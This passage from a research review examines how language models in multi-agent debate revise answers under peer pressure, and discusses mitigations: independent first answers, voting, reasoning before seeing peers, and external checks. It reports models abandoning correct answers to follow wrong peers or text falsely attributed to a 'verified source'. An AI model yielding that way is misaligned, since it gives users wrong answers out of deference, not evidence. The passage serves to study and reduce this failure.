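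Hu also tried changing a model's activations along a direction linked to correctness, and concludes that this alters how often the model revises its answers but not whether the revisions are harmful or beneficial. The evidence for this is weaker. At moderate settings, the rates of harmful and beneficial revision stayed together largely because neither changed much. At the strongest setting for Qwen2.5 3B, harmful revisions fell from 96% to about 34%, while beneficial ones fell from 98% to about two thirds. Hu considers this setting unusable because it loses so many corrections, but it reduced harmful revisions more than beneficial ones, and would help a group that faces correct and incorrect challenges equally often. Llama showed no comparable effect.

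The basic argument holds by definition, but how much it matters in practice depends on the information the filter gets. In Hu's experiments, peers gave only their answers. In a real debate, a peer may point out a specific mistake, and a filter that checks it uses information that the model's initial confidence did not reflect.

Without such information, a group's outcome in Hu's experiments depended largely on whether most of its models started out right. On questions about misconceptions, groups reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time when most models started out right, and at most 32% of the time when most started out wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 models didn't help. Groups that mixed different models got 60% to 66% right, while their best member got 71% to 77%. Using a simple simulation, Hu estimates that a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent these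 failures.

### Keeping first answers independent

The easiest protection is to have every model answer before it reads anything from the others. Many debate programs already do this, but in some the second model sees the first one's answer and only comments on it. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, started with a program of this second kind, using three copies of Llama 3 8B in different expert roles. Having each model write its first draft independently raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

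Restricting the discussion helped more. A version in which the copies exchanged no messages and each saw only the solutions from the previous round gained 7.4 points, while a prompt that told the copies to be critical added 1.1. Longer discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy overall, while adding copies slightly raised it. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from additional independent answers than from additional rounds.

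Kaesberg and colleagues also asked copies to review the group's final answer. On the same kind of question, reviewers challenged the answer about 60% less often when they could read the discussion behind it. Showing a reviewer only the answer is therefore a simple way to keep its judgment independent. But the challenges did not improve the answers, and on reasoning tasks they made them slightly worse.

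A group can also vote without discussion. *Debate or Vote* found that this keeps most of the benefit of debate. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a vote among five answers beat plain debate in nine of 12 comparisons and used a fifth as many replies.

Recording the first answers is useful even if a discussion follows, because a program can then detect when models disagreed or changed their answers. Elahi and colleagues describe systems that use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate, and disagreement could be used the same way. In the study by Hao and colleagues, five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on only about a fifth of exam questions. Sending just those questions to a more expensive check would save most of the cost of checking them all, but any errors that all five copies shared would go unchecked.

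### Checking the answer itself

In the Swedish example, the record would show that A and B both changed from 1967 to 1963, but not which year is right. By Hu's argument, the models' own signals would be an unreliable guide. Looking up the date would settle the question. Hu's paper and Hussain and Nielbo's paper both conclude that a group needs evidence from outside the exchange, but neither tests a search tool or an external checker. The closest test had models produce the evidence themselves.

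Hussain and Nielbo showed models their peers' answers and had the models work through the question before committing to an answer. They divided the 57 MMLU subjects into 20 where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that mostly require recall. In the 20 subjects, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. No other method clearly improved both. Neither changed significantly in the recall subjects.

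Reasoning also failed to avoid the trade-off on graduate-level science questions, where receptivity fell by 10 points. A model could in principle derive the answers, but these models got only 37% of them right, and a faulty derivation is not evidence. The method also uses up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, while the other prompts needed only a one-token answer. Hussain and Nielbo recommend having the model derive its answer before it sees its peers' answers. They didn't test that order, but it would fit Ni's finding that a model is harder to mislead when its own earlier reasoning is in the prompt.

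When a program can check an answer, the result doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. A program can do arithmetic directly, and it can run code against tests, though it will miss errors that the tests don't cover. A proof checker can confirm each step of a formal proof, provided that someone has translated the question into formal language correctly. C's 99% confidence doesn't affect any of these checks.

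Facts such as dates can be checked by retrieval, but this is less reliable because the model still has to use what it reads. Before any extra training, the four models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected only 54% to 64% of their wrong answers on average after reading a reference note that supported the right one. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, the rates fell to between 40% and 56%. Giving a group retrieved text as a reference is therefore better than having one participant report it. The program should also fetch the text itself, because several models abandon right answers when a prompt merely attributes a wrong one to a "verified source".

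Many answers have no such check, including moral judgments, essay grades and forecasts. In these cases, Hussain and Nielbo advise developers to decide which error is worse, following a wrong peer or ignoring a right one, and to report how often their system makes each.
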